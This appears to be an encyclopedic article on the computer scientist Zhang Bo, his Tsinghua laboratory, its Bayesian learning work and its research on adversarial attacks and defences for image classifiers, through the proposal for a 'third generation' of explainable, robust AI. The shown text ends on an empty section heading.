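# Zhang Bo's influence on AI safety research in China

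## Zhang Bo, his laboratory and the Bayesian work of Zhu Jun, to 2017

Zhang Bo, born in 1935, is a Chinese computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. He has argued that deep learning, the technique behind most current artificial intelligence (AI), fails too easily when its inputs change. He wants China to build a "third generation" of AI that is explainable, robust and safe, and that combines the knowledge-driven methods of early AI with the data-driven methods that displaced them. Zhu Jun took his doctorate under Zhang. Zhu's machine-learning group at Tsinghua, also known as TSAIL, has studied attacks on image classifiers and defences against them since 2017. It is harder to determine how far the work of Zhu and others reflects Zhang's own ideas than their academic lineage suggests.

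According to his official Tsinghua University biography, *张钹院士简介*, Zhang graduated from the Department of Automatic Control in 1958 and stayed on to teach. He was a visiting scholar in AI at the University of Illinois from 1980 to 1982. He joined the Academy in 1995, directed the State Key Laboratory of Intelligent Technology and Systems, and sat on the robotics expert group of the 863 programme, a state plan for high-technology research. Sina's *中国AI，一条没断过的清华血脉* (2026), a popular article that gives no sources, adds that Zhang moved to computer science in 1978, taught an introductory AI course from materials he compiled himself, and worked by post with the mathematician Zhang Ling of Anhui University while abroad. It says they both wrote very small on very thin paper to save postage.

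### Solving a problem at several levels of detail

The two Zhangs' theory starts from the ease with which people move between levels of detail. Someone planning a long drive, for example, chooses the motorways first and the streets last. Zhang and Zhang (2005), in *Quotient space based multi-granular computing*, treated this ability as a basic feature of human problem solving and observed that a program confined to a single level usually faces a very large computation. Their formal account, already presented in *The Quotient Space Theory of Problem Solving* (Zhang and Zhang, 2003), treats a problem as a set of objects, their attributes and the structure that relates them. Grouping the objects that are equivalent for the purpose at hand produces a smaller set, called a quotient space, on which a coarser version of the problem can be defined.

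Suppose that two-way roads join 10,000 towns, divided into 100 regions of 100 towns each, and a program must determine whether a lorry can get from one town to another. The coarse version of the problem treats each region as a point and joins two points if any road crosses between those regions. If no chain of regions links the start to the destination, no chain of towns does either, and the program can stop after examining 100 points. If a chain of regions does link them, the lorry may still be unable to cross one of those regions. But if the towns within every region are connected to one another, a coarse route guarantees a real one, though the route the program finds may not be the shortest. For a coarse route through five regions, the program then searches the 100 towns in each, examining 600 points in total instead of 10,000. In a later account from Anhui, Zhang, Zhang and Xu prove theorems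 for both "no" and "yes" answers and apply the method to shortest paths in a complex network.

This theory is about how much computation a search requires, and it does not address safety. Before he criticized deep learning, Zhang had also worked on the neural networks that preceded it. His Tsinghua University biography credits him with quantitative results on the standard models and a new method for constructing them.

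### What a neural network is, and how it can fail

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units. *迈向第三代人工智能* (Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2020) describes the oldest version, in which a unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs 1 if the sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Deep learning uses many layers of similar units whose outputs vary more smoothly. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network's outputs match a collection of examples.

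An adversarial example is an input altered slightly, often invisibly to people, so that a model gets it wrong. This can happen even in a single unit, because many small changes add up. For example, a unit might multiply each of a picture's 10,000 pixels by a weight of either +0.1 or −0.1 and add the results. If each pixel with a positive weight is raised by 0.01 and each pixel with a negative weight is lowered by 0.01, every change adds 0.001 to the sum. The total rises by 10, although no pixel looks different. Robustness is how well a model keeps working when someone alters its inputs, or when they differ from its training data.

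### The laboratory

Zhu writes in *Short Biography*, "My thesis advisor was Prof. Bo Zhang." He took all three of his degrees at Tsinghua, in 2005, 2007 and 2009. He also spent about three years at Microsoft Research Asia, from 2004 to 2007. With support from the Chinese government, he then visited the laboratory of Eric Xing, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, and he went again in 2008. He moved there as a postdoctoral researcher after his doctorate, returned to Tsinghua in September 2011, and held an adjunct post at Carnegie Mellon from 2015 to 2018.

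An undated membership page at Tsinghua University lists Zhang as director of the laboratory and Zhu as co-director. The page must predate September 2017, because it lists Sun Shengyang as an undergraduate, and Sun had left for Toronto by then. It lists Su Hang as a postdoctoral researcher. According to the author notes in Zhang and colleagues, Su received a doctorate from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 2014, and so joined the group as a colleague rather than as Zhang's doctoral student. The graduate students include Chen Jianfei, Shi Jiaxin, Li Chongxuan and Tian Tian, and Deng Zhijie was still an undergraduate. The page does not match students with supervisors, so for most of these younger people it is evidence only of a tie to the laboratory, not of a closer tie to Zhang.

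The page does not list Dong Yinpeng, first author of several of the group's papers on adversarial examples. Dong was a student of Zhu's, and so is two steps from Zhang. Dong and Zhu's joint papers, also co-authored with Su, go back to 2017.

### Bayesian learning

Zhu's speciality was Bayesian learning, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses and updates them as data arrive. The update follows Bayes' rule:

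p(h | d) = p(d | h) × p(h) / p(d)

Here h is a hypothesis and d is the data. The prior, p(h), is the probability of the hypothesis before anyone has seen the data. The likelihood, p(d | h), is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. The result, p(h | d), is the posterior. Dividing by p(d), the overall probability of the data, makes the posteriors of all the hypotheses add up to one.

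Two boxes contain balls, 80% of them red in box A and 40% in box B. Someone has picked one of the boxes out of sight, and based on past experience the probability is 0.3 that it is A and 0.7 that it is B. A ball drawn from the box is red and is put back. Multiplying each box's probability by its share of red balls gives 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for A and 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 for B, so the probability of A rises to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.28), or about 0.46. A second red ball raises it to 0.63. A system that settled on the more likely box would predict another red ball with probability 0.8. A Bayesian system averages over both boxes, and 0.63 × 0.8 + 0.37 × 0.4 gives a more cautious estimate of about 0.65.

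In *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2014) put this handling of uncertainty first among the method's advantages, and its ability to incorporate domain knowledge second. They also acknowledged the standard complaint that Bayesian computation is often too slow even for small problems. Zhang is the last of the survey's four authors, so he put his name to the Bayesian programme, but the author list does not show what he contributed to it.

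### Regularized Bayesian inference

A prior is an awkward place to store expert knowledge. Experts find it hard to express what they know as a probability distribution over many parameters at once, and whatever they do express reaches the answer only indirectly, by way of Bayes' rule. Zhu, Chen and Xing (2012), in *Bayesian Inference with Posterior Regularization and applications to Infinite Latent SVMs*, proposed to act on the posterior itself. They named the method regularized Bayesian inference, or RegBayes, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published the paper in 2014. (This Chen is Chen Ning of Tsinghua, not Chen Jianfei.)

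The derivation begins by rewriting Bayes' rule as a search for the best distribution. Among all distributions q over the possible models M, the Bayesian posterior is the one that minimizes

KL(q ‖ prior) − E_q[log p(D | M)]

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution lies from another, which is zero only when the two coincide. The KL term keeps q close to the prior. The other term is the average, under q, of the log-probability that the models give to the data D, and it pulls q towards models that explain the data well. Once Bayes' rule has this form, nothing prevents a researcher from adding a further term. In the compact notation of the survey by Zhu and colleagues, with M again for the model, RegBayes minimizes

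KL(q ‖ p(M | D)) + c × Ω(q; D)

where p(M | D) is the ordinary posterior, Ω is a penalty that grows as q violates some requirement, and c sets how much the requirement counts. With c at zero, the ordinary posterior comes back unchanged.

To see what the extra term does in the two-box example, suppose a trustworthy outsider reports that the next ball will be red with a probability of at most 0.6. The Bayesian answer of 0.65 breaks that limit. If the limit is strict, RegBayes picks the distribution closest to the posterior among those that meet it, which gives each box a probability of 0.5. Zhu and colleagues proved that for a broad class of requirements on averages, the solution is the old posterior multiplied by an exponential factor that shifts weight towards models in line with the requirement. In the example, this factor lowers the odds on box A from 12:7 to 1:1. A prior of 0.2 for box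 A would have led to the same result, but nobody could have known to choose 0.2 before seeing the draws. In some cases, no combination of prior and likelihood reproduces the RegBayes answer.

In practice the requirement was often that the model predict accurately. When a model has to describe the words of a document and also predict its label, fitting the words outweighs fitting the label, because a document may have hundreds of words but has only one label. A penalty on bad predictions corrects this directly. The 2014 paper applied the idea to support vector machines, classifiers that try to separate categories by the widest possible margin. For every training example, the average score of the true label had to exceed the score of each other label by a set amount, and any shortfall was penalized. The prior did not fix the number of hidden features the model would use.

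The method improved results, but unevenly. On 3,411 animal photographs in 13 categories, it reached 53.3% accuracy, against 50.0% for a procedure that found features first and trained the classifier afterwards. An earlier large-margin model did slightly better, at 53.8%, but only with the number of features tuned in advance. On 1,078 video frames, the advantage over the two-step procedure was one percentage point, no more than the spread between runs. The gains were larger on tasks with several related labels. On a set of scene data, the F1 score, which balances missed labels against false ones, rose from 0.49 to 0.58.

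None of these experiments altered inputs to deceive the model, so RegBayes was not research on adversarial robustness. It is relevant to Zhang's later programme because it lets researchers add knowledge to a model. Zhu and colleagues describe a companion project that fed domain knowledge into a Bayesian model and learned how much weight to give each piece, which matters when the knowledge comes from a crowd and some of it is wrong. They also warned that the added freedom may make a regularized posterior inconsistent, meaning it can fail to converge on the truth as data accumulate, and they left that problem for later.

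### ZhuSuan

By 2017 the group was applying Bayesian methods to neural networks, a combination known as Bayesian deep learning. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2017) presented *ZhuSuan*, a software library for this work, named after the Chinese abacus and built on TensorFlow, Google's toolkit for neural networks. An ordinary network finishes training with one value for each weight, while a Bayesian neural network keeps a probability distribution over the values. Different plausible weights can then give different predictions for an unfamiliar input, which is a sign that the prediction should not be trusted.

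The exact posterior over so many weights usually can't be computed. One way to approximate it is variational inference, which takes a simpler family of distributions and finds the member closest to the true posterior. Working out the equations by hand for each new model is slow and error-prone, and ZhuSuan was meant to spare researchers much of that work. Its simplest worked example is a model that predicts yes or no from a weighted sum of inputs, with a bell-curve prior on the weights.

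1. The user gives each weight an approximate posterior of its own, a bell curve with an adjustable centre and width. The true posterior has correlations between weights, which this shortcut ignores.
2. The program draws weights from the curves and records how probable each draw was.
3. It computes how well the drawn weights agree with the prior and the data, and combines this with the result of step 2 into a score, the evidence lower bound. The higher the average score, the closer the approximation is to the true posterior.
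4. The user chooses a way to estimate the slope of the score. For bell curves it helps to write each weight as the centre plus the width times a random number, because the score then varies smoothly with centre and width.
5. TensorFlow's standard optimizer adjusts the centres and widths, much as it would train an ordinary network.

In the introduction, Shi and colleagues wrote that ordinary networks can be vulnerable to adversarial attacks "partly because of the lack of uncertainty modeling", and mentioned automated driving and health care as fields where this could hold the technology back. They offered this as motivation for the library. The conjecture is plausible but has an obvious weakness, because an attacker can also look for alterations that leave the model both wrong and confident. The group still pursued the idea, and Deng's *Bayesian Deep Learning* lists detecting adversarial examples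 by their uncertainty among later results.

### Tsinghua and Carnegie Mellon

The mathematics of RegBayes draws more on work at Carnegie Mellon than on Zhang's. Xing co-wrote the paper, but Zhang did not. Zhu and colleagues present the method as a generalization of earlier research, including a 2009 paper by Zhu and Xing, and their review of related work cites nothing by Zhang. Zhang is also not listed as an author of ZhuSuan, for which Zhu is the corresponding author. Zhu first went to Xing's laboratory while he was still Zhang's doctoral student, so the two influences overlapped in time. But the Bayesian papers show no sign of quotient spaces, and Zhu's biography does not credit Zhang with the choice of subject.

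Zhang supplied an institutional base for this work. Zhu and Chen Ning wrote the RegBayes paper at the state key laboratory that Zhang had once directed, with Chinese grants, while American military and science agencies paid for Xing's share. Zhang had supervised Zhu and then ran a laboratory with him, and several of the students on its membership page went on to write ZhuSuan. Zhang's own programme came to rely in part on methods that Zhu had developed with Xing. When Zhang and colleagues set out the case for third-generation AI in 2020, they presented RegBayes and ZhuSuan as their team's work on bringing knowledge into deep learning.

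## Attacks on image classifiers and defences against them, from 2017

Christian Szegedy and colleagues, working in North America, described adversarial examples in 2013, four years before Zhu Jun's group published on them. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, a 2023 paper from Zhu's group by Liu, Dong and colleagues, credits Szegedy's team with first demonstrating them in deep networks. Zhu's group entered the field with an attack and a defence, and both won prizes in a contest that Google Brain ran in 2017 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS.

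### The momentum attack

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, a number that measures the network's error on an example. An attacker who knows the weights can instead adjust an image's pixels to raise the loss. For each pixel, the gradient of the loss gives how fast the loss would rise or fall if that pixel became slightly brighter. The simplest attack changes each pixel's value once, by a fixed amount ε, in the direction that raises the loss. An iterative attack divides ε into smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one.

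A single step often fails because the gradient is only accurate close to the original picture. Many small steps nearly always fool the network whose gradient they follow, but the resulting picture seldom fools a different one. This is a problem in a black-box attack, where the attacker does not know the target's weights and must build the adversarial example on a substitute. The attack then depends on transferability, the tendency of an example made against one model to fool others. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the target.

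Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, borrowed a device from the training of networks. Each step follows a running total of the gradients so far, instead of the latest gradient alone:

gₜ₊₁ = μ × gₜ + ∇J(xₜ, y) / ‖∇J(xₜ, y)‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + α × sign(gₜ₊₁)

1. The program starts from the original picture x₀ and a running total g₀ of zero. It sets the step size α to ε divided by the number of steps.
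2. It computes ∇J(xₜ, y), the gradient of the loss J for the current picture xₜ and the true label y.
3. It divides this gradient by the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Gradients vary greatly in size from step to step, and a very large one would otherwise swamp the rest.
4. It multiplies the old total by a decay factor μ and adds the new gradient. With μ at 1, every earlier gradient counts in full. With μ at 0, the method is the ordinary iterative attack.
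5. It moves each pixel up by α where the total is positive and down by α where it is negative, and goes back to the second step until it has used up all its steps.

Suppose the gradient at one pixel is +3, then −1, then +2. The ordinary attack moves the pixel up, down and up again. With μ at 1, the running total is 3, then 2, then 4, so the pixel moves up three times.

Networks trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between categories, but each also has odd regions of its own around a given picture. Dong and colleagues argue that the ordinary attack tends to get stuck in such a region, where its success depends on a quirk of one network, and that changing the picture in a steadier direction moves it past the region. They measured the angle between successive changes and found that momentum made the direction more stable. They also mention a simpler possibility, that steady steps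 take the picture further from the original, just as the pixel in the example ends three steps away instead of one. They did not test the two explanations against each other.

The effect was large. The test used 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, and the table gives the percentage that fooled each network. The attacker used only the first network, Inception v3, and could change each pixel by at most 16 levels on a brightness scale from 0 to 255.

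| Attack built on Inception v3 | Inception v3 | Inception v4 | Inception-ResNet v2 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 72.3 | 28.2 | 26.2 | 25.3 |
| Ten steps | 100.0 | 22.8 | 19.9 | 16.2 |
| Ten steps with momentum | 100.0 | 48.8 | 48.0 | 35.6 |

These attacks fooled networks trained on adversarial examples much less often, at most 15.2% of the time. Dong and colleagues then attacked several networks at once by averaging the networks' raw scores for each category and following the gradient of the combined loss. Examples built on six networks fooled a seventh, adversarially trained one in 23% to 40% of cases, compared with 10% to 19% without momentum. The method won both attack tracks of the contest, one for causing any error and one for causing a chosen error. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, a December 2025 paper, adds a new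 technique to the group's attack and to seven related ones, and uses the originals as baselines.

Zhang and colleagues took their illustration of deep learning's fragility from this work. Inception v3 correctly classified a photograph of the Alps with 94.39% confidence. After ten steps of the momentum attack, the picture looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a dog with 99.99% confidence. With the settings used in the experiments, each step moves a pixel by 1.6 brightness levels, so no pixel ends more than 16 levels from its original value. The network was more confident in its wrong answer than it had been in the right one, so a user who relied on the confidence score would have had no warning.

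### Cleaning the picture first

The group won the contest's defence track by removing the attacker's noise before the picture reached the classifier. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) first trained a network to turn an altered picture back into the original, pixel by pixel. On the more heavily altered of their white-box test pictures, this denoiser cut the average distance from the original by more than 60%, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%.

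The small errors that remained grew from layer to layer inside the classifier. Near its output, a cleaned picture caused almost as much disturbance as an untreated one. Liao and colleagues therefore trained the denoiser to minimize a different quantity:

L = ‖f(x̂) − f(x)‖₁

Here x is the original picture, x̂ is the cleaned one, and f gives the values a picture produces in one of the classifier's top layers. The double bars denote the sum of the absolute differences. During training, the denoiser cleans an altered picture, the classifier processes both the cleaned picture and the original, and the difference between their values in that layer is used to adjust the denoiser. The classifier's weights stay fixed, and the procedure needs no labels. The training set consisted of 30,000 photographs, each altered in seven ways.

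The version of the denoiser that compared the classifier's final scores kept accuracy at 75.2% when pixels could change by 4 levels and 69.2% when they could change by 16. Ensemble adversarial training, which trains a classifier on adversarial examples made against several networks, gave 69.8% and 58.0%. The denoiser lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures by only half a percentage point, to 76.2%. The cleaned pictures contained more pixel noise than the altered ones, because the denoiser had learned to remove some of the attacker's noise and also to add noise that counteracted it.

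For the contest, the group put a denoiser in front of each of four classifiers and averaged the classifiers' scores. The entry faced 156 attacks submitted by the competing teams and placed first among 107 entries, scoring 0.953 to the runner-up's 0.924. Zhang and colleagues report that the denoiser also won an invitational contest in Las Vegas in 2018.

### Networks that disagree about wrong answers

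An ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, offers limited protection because networks trained separately on the same pictures often make similar predictions, and an adversarial example that fools one may fool them all. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019) trained the networks together to make their predictions differ. They encouraged disagreement only about the wrong answers, because disagreement about the right one would harm accuracy.

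For each training picture, the program takes the probabilities that each network assigns to the labels, removes the one for the true label and scales the rest into a vector of length one. The diversity of the ensemble is the square of the volume that the vectors span. For two networks, it equals 1 − c², where c is the cosine of the angle between the vectors.

Suppose both networks give "dog", the right label, a probability of 0.7. If both give 0.2 to "cat" and 0.1 to "car", the arrows coincide and the diversity is 0. If one of them instead gives 0.1 to "cat" and 0.2 to "car", c is 0.8 and the diversity is 0.36. If one gives all of the remaining 0.3 to "cat" and the other gives it all to "car", the arrows are at right angles and the diversity is 1, the maximum.

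Training then minimizes

(sum of the networks' ordinary losses) − α × H − β × log(diversity)

where α and β set the weight of the two added terms. H is the entropy of the average prediction, which grows as the ensemble spreads its probability over more labels. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term achieves nothing without it. Each network would do best by putting all its probability on the true label, and would have nothing left over to disagree about. With both terms, three networks and ten categories, the ideal solution assigns each network three of the nine wrong labels, with no overlap.

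They tested three small networks on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures in ten categories. Under an iterative attack that could change each pixel by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the new diverse ensemble kept 48.4% accuracy, against 23.4% for an ordinary one. With changes of 0.02, the figures were 30.4% and 6.6%. Accuracy on unaltered pictures rose slightly. The benefit was smaller with 100 categories, where the diverse ensemble scored 18.3% and the ordinary one 11.7% with changes of 0.01.

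### Attacks fitted to the defences

Such an accuracy figure shows only how well a defence works against the attacks its designers tried. Liao and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks were what other researchers call oblivious, because the attacker knew the classifier but did not know that a denoiser processed images before they reached it. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called for a harder test, the adaptive attack, which the attacker designs after the defence is fully specified, using full knowledge of it.

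Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, carried out such a test on the denoiser. Because the denoiser is a neural network, they could treat it and the classifier as one longer network and follow the gradient through both. They used projected gradient descent, a standard iterative attack that starts from a random point within the permitted range and keeps the picture within that range at each step. Liao and colleagues had reported 75.2% accuracy against changes of at most 4 levels out of 255. Athalye and Carlini reduced this to 0%, and also succeeded every time in making the classifier give a wrong label of their choice.

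Liao and colleagues had argued that white-box attacks are less likely in practice, so resistance to black-box attacks is more valuable. Athalye and Carlini answered that any serious attacker would allow for a possible defence, and that even a black-box attacker may know which kind is in use. In their experience, defences that fail white-box tests tend to fail black-box ones too. They did not run a black-box attack on the denoiser, so the contest score is still a valid measure of its resistance to the attacks entered there, but their result refutes any wider claim of robustness.

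Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke the diverse ensemble almost as quickly, in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. They noticed two oddities in the published results. The ensemble appeared to be more robust than a leading adversarially trained model, and an attack with a random start did worse than nearly the same attack without one. They suspected that the original attacks, which took only ten small steps, had stopped too early. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Increasing the number of steps to 50 then cut it to 20%, and 250 steps cut it to 10%. Running the attack three times on each image cut it to 7%. They then switched to an attack that starts from a badly distorted image and moves back towards the original along the boundary between right and wrong answers. This cut accuracy to 5%, and repeating it a few times cut it to 0%.

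Two later defences by Pang and colleagues also failed. The first replaced the usual training loss, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell below 0.5% when Tramèr and colleagues attacked the quantity the classifier used to choose a label. The second mixed each input with randomly chosen images. Pang and colleagues had reported about 57% accuracy under their own adaptive attack, but a stronger attack reduced this to 43.9%, close to the 42.5% that the underlying adversarially trained network achieved alone.

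These failures do not show that the Tsinghua group was unusually careless. Tramèr and colleagues examined thirteen defences from leading conferences and weakened every one, although most of the designers had tried adaptive attacks of their own. They concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because each must be tailored to a particular defence.

Zhang is not an author of the papers on the momentum attack, the denoiser or the ensemble, or of those on the benchmarks and diffusion classifier described below. But in their 2020 article, he, Zhu and Su conclude from this history that most defences rest on trial and error and that later attacks soon break many of them. When they discuss the group's own two defences, they report the successes but not the defeats. They blame the failures of defences partly on deep learning's lack of any real understanding of a problem, and propose combining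 data with knowledge. The record supports their account of trial and error better than their proposed remedy, because adversarial training, the defence that held up best in the group's own tests, uses no such knowledge.

### Common tests

Because so many results depended on the choice of attack, the group began to test defences side by side. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019, published at a conference in 2020), Dong, Fu and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 models. They plotted curves showing how accuracy fell as the attacker was allowed larger pixel changes or more steps, rather than reporting a single accuracy figure. Which of two models does better can depend on the point chosen on the curve. For example, TRADES, an adversarially trained model, did better than another such model when pixels could change by 0.05, but worse when they could change by 0.15.

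Adversarial training was the most effective defence in the benchmark. This method repeatedly attacks the network during training and adjusts its weights so that it classifies the altered pictures correctly. Under an iterative white-box attack on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, two adversarially trained models kept 48.3% and 56.8% accuracy, while an undefended network fell to zero. The group's own diverse ensemble kept 12.2% under the same attack and 2.4% under one that used only its output probabilities. The group's momentum attack transferred better than the ordinary iterative attack on ImageNet, but not on CIFAR-10. Dong, Fu and colleagues suggest that attacks overfit the substitute network less on CIFAR-10 because its pictures are small.

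Liu and colleagues extended the approach to 55 ImageNet models in a 2025 study in the *International Journal of Computer Vision*. Their curves help settle whether transformers, a newer type of network, resist attacks better than older convolutional networks. Earlier teams had disagreed because they allowed changes of different sizes. In the new study, adversarial training worked better on transformers, and the best design kept more than 60% accuracy with changes of up to 4 levels.

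Training that makes a model more robust to attacks can, however, make it less robust to unfamiliar images. Liu and colleagues also tested the models on pictures that differed from their training data for ordinary reasons, such as an unusual viewpoint or style. In one large convolutional network, adversarial training lowered accuracy on normal photographs from 84.3% to 78.1% and on a set of naturally difficult ones from 41.3% to 14.1%, but raised accuracy on sketches from 40.1% to 45.1%. Liu and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks rely more on shape and less on fine detail, which would explain the gain on sketches.

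### Bayes' rule as a defence

In *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2024), Chen, Dong, Su, Zhu and colleagues returned to the Bayesian methods the group started with. A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove random noise from pictures, and people mostly use it to generate new ones. Chen and colleagues turned such a model into a classifier without training it on any attack. For each possible label, the program adds noise to the picture and has the model predict that noise, assuming that the label is correct. A small error means that the picture is probable given the label. If all labels are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule makes the probability of each label y proportional to p(x | y), the probability of the picture x given that label. The program estimates log p(x | y) as minus the average error, up to a constant. With two labels and errors of 2 and 3,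 the first label gets a probability of about 73%. Before this calculation, the program adjusts the picture slightly to make it more probable under the model, which helps to undo the attacker's changes.

On CIFAR-10, the classifier kept 75.67% accuracy against adaptive attacks that could change pixel values by up to 8 levels, 4.77 percentage points more than the best adversarially trained model in the comparison. Bayes' rule alone does not explain this result, because Tramèr and colleagues had already broken another team's classifier of the same general kind, with an attack that succeeded every time on CIFAR-10. The designers of the new classifier chose the attacks used to test it, so a better attack could still lower its accuracy.

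Researchers commonly compare results between laboratories on the public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues introduced in *RobustBench* (2020). It tests models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and restricts the kinds of model that may enter because a fixed set can overestimate the robustness of an unusual design. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, again with changes of up to 8 levels, while the best classifiers get nearly every unaltered CIFAR-10 picture right.

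## The Tsinghua institute and the call for safe, controllable AI, 2018 to 2022

Tsinghua University announced its Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 28 June 2018, at a symposium with Google in Beijing. According to Synced's *Tsinghua University Launches Institute For AI; Hires Google's Jeff Dean As Advisor* (2018), Zhang, by then in his eighties, became dean, and Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, headed the academic committee. The institute planned to concentrate on theory and to work with companies such as Google, Tencent and Sogou. Neither that article nor Boynton's *Tsinghua Uni Founds AI Research Institute Lead by CAS Academician* (2018) listed safety among the institute's aims.

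Safety became prominent a year later, when Zhang opened the institute's Center for Fundamental Theories on 13 May 2019, with Zhu as its director. Xinhua's *Chinese university aims to bring trust, resilience to next-generation AI* (2019) reports that the centre would study the theory behind third-generation AI to make models more trustworthy and harder to misuse. Zhang said that second-generation systems were weak in explainability and robustness, and that safety-critical uses would need systems that were better in both respects. Zhu planned to recruit from around the world and hold an annual open meeting, but he warned that progress in basic theory is hard to predict. In September the institute added a centre for big data, which was to draw on cognitive and social science as well as data science, according to the Chinese Academy of Sciences' *Tsinghua University Unveils Research Center on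 Big Data Intelligence* (2019). Zhang has since become the institute's honorary dean.

### The case for a third generation

Zhang, Zhu and Su all gave the institute as their address in their 2020 article, a review for the seventieth anniversary of the journal *Scientia Sinica*. In their scheme, the first generation of AI is symbolic, with programs that reason from facts and rules written by people, and the second is deep learning.

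Zhang and colleagues compare the first two generations of AI using their most famous game-playing programs. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, needed knowledge, algorithms and computing power. Its knowledge came from 700,000 master games and from masters who helped tune about 6,000 parameters. AlphaGo, which beat a Go champion in 2016, needed data, algorithms and computing power. One version, AlphaGo Zero, produced its own data by playing millions of games against itself. A third-generation system would use knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power.

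Why should data not be enough? A learning program sees pairs (x, y), such as a picture and its label, and looks for a function that turns x into y. Zhang and colleagues write the search as

f* = arg min E_D[ℓ(f(x), y)], for f in F

F is the family of functions that the network can represent, ℓ measures the error on one pair, and E_D averages that error over the data D. The result, f*, is the function with the lowest average error. It approaches the true function as examples accumulate, provided that three assumptions hold:

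1. Independence: the choice of error measure and of network does not depend on the data.
2. Large capacity: the number of examples grows without limit.
3. Completeness: the examples leave nothing out and contain no noise.

A small case shows why the third matters. Suppose the true rule is y = x², but a program sees only examples where x is 0 or 1. The rule y = x also fits all of them. A million more such examples would not distinguish the two rules, yet at x = 3, y = x gives 3 and y = x² gives 9.

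Zhang and colleagues argue that real data always break this assumption because observation and measurement are uncertain. The choice of network then becomes critical, because one that is too simple misses the pattern and one that is too complex also learns the noise. Researchers can penalize complexity during training, but a network trained on poor data will still do badly on new cases.

Their second explanation concerns what networks learn from pictures. The group examined VGG-16, a standard image classifier, and found a unit in one of its later layers that responded most strongly to a small patch of a bird's head. The network relied on that patch to recognize birds. Adversarial pictures of a person, a beer bottle and a horse contained similar patches and activated the same unit, so the network classified them as birds. Zhang and colleagues conclude that deep learning finds recurring fragments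 rather than meaningful parts.

### Two spaces, one space, three spaces

In the dual-space model, a program would handle sights and sounds as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and would reason with symbols, such as words and rules. The difficult step is converting vectors into symbols, which Zhang and colleagues call raising. They want knowledge to guide it. To recognize a dog, for instance, the program would find legs, a head and a tail, and then combine them. The word "dog" had a meaning only for the programmer in older symbolic programs, but in this design its meaning would come from the program's own perception. The program would learn the meaning of ideas such as eating or sleeping by acting in the world, through trial and error.

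For the reasoning half, they point to Watson, the IBM system that won the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson drew on text equivalent to 200 million pages, produced about 100 candidate answers to a question, and scored each one against further evidence, taking into account how reliable the source was.

Zhang and colleagues rely mostly on their own team's work for the perception half. Triple-GAN, from 2017, trains three networks together. One generates a picture for a given label, another assigns a label to a given picture, and a third learns to distinguish these pairs from genuine ones. Training them together improves the second network, the classifier. Zhang and colleagues describe what the generator has learned as the "intrinsic semantics" of the object. This is a generous reading, since a network can draw a convincing dog without representing its legs or tail separately. Another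 experiment limited a six-layer network to a few active units at a time. After training on pictures with plain backgrounds, some output units responded to the whole outline of a face, a car, an elephant or a bird, but did not pick out its parts. Zhang and colleagues concede that this falls short of symbols.

The single-space model keeps everything in vectors, which computers process quickly. Words therefore have to become vectors too. One method, Word2Vec, adjusts the vectors until each word predicts its neighbours in real sentences:

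p(c | w) = exp(v_c · v_w) / Σ exp(v_c′ · v_w)

Here w is a word, c is a possible neighbour, and v_c · v_w is a score that is high when their vectors point the same way. The sum runs over all possible neighbours c′. If "cup" scores 2 beside "tea", "engine" scores 0, and there are no other candidates, "cup" gets a probability of 0.88. Words that appear near similar words end up with similar vectors, so the vectors carry some of the words' meaning.

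Knowledge can then influence the training of a network directly. In one of the group's studies, the quantity to minimize was

−log p(y | x, h) + λ × L(φ(x), s)

The first term is the ordinary loss on the task. In the second, φ(x) is the network's internal features, s is the topics extracted from accompanying text, L measures the mismatch between them, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts. A person can name the features of a network trained this way, which makes its decisions easier to trace. A harder test combined a picture, a textbook chapter on plate tectonics and a multiple-choice question about the number of layers below the continental crust. Zhang and colleagues report that systems did only slightly better than random guessing on such questions.

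Their final proposal, the triple-space model, combines the two designs. It has raw features at one end, symbols at the other, and vectors with partial meaning in between, with information passing in both directions. They argue for pursuing both approaches because scientists know too little about the brain to be sure that the dual-space route will work, and nobody knows how far deep learning can be improved. The triple-space model is therefore more a research strategy than a design that an engineer could build.

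### From fragility to symbols

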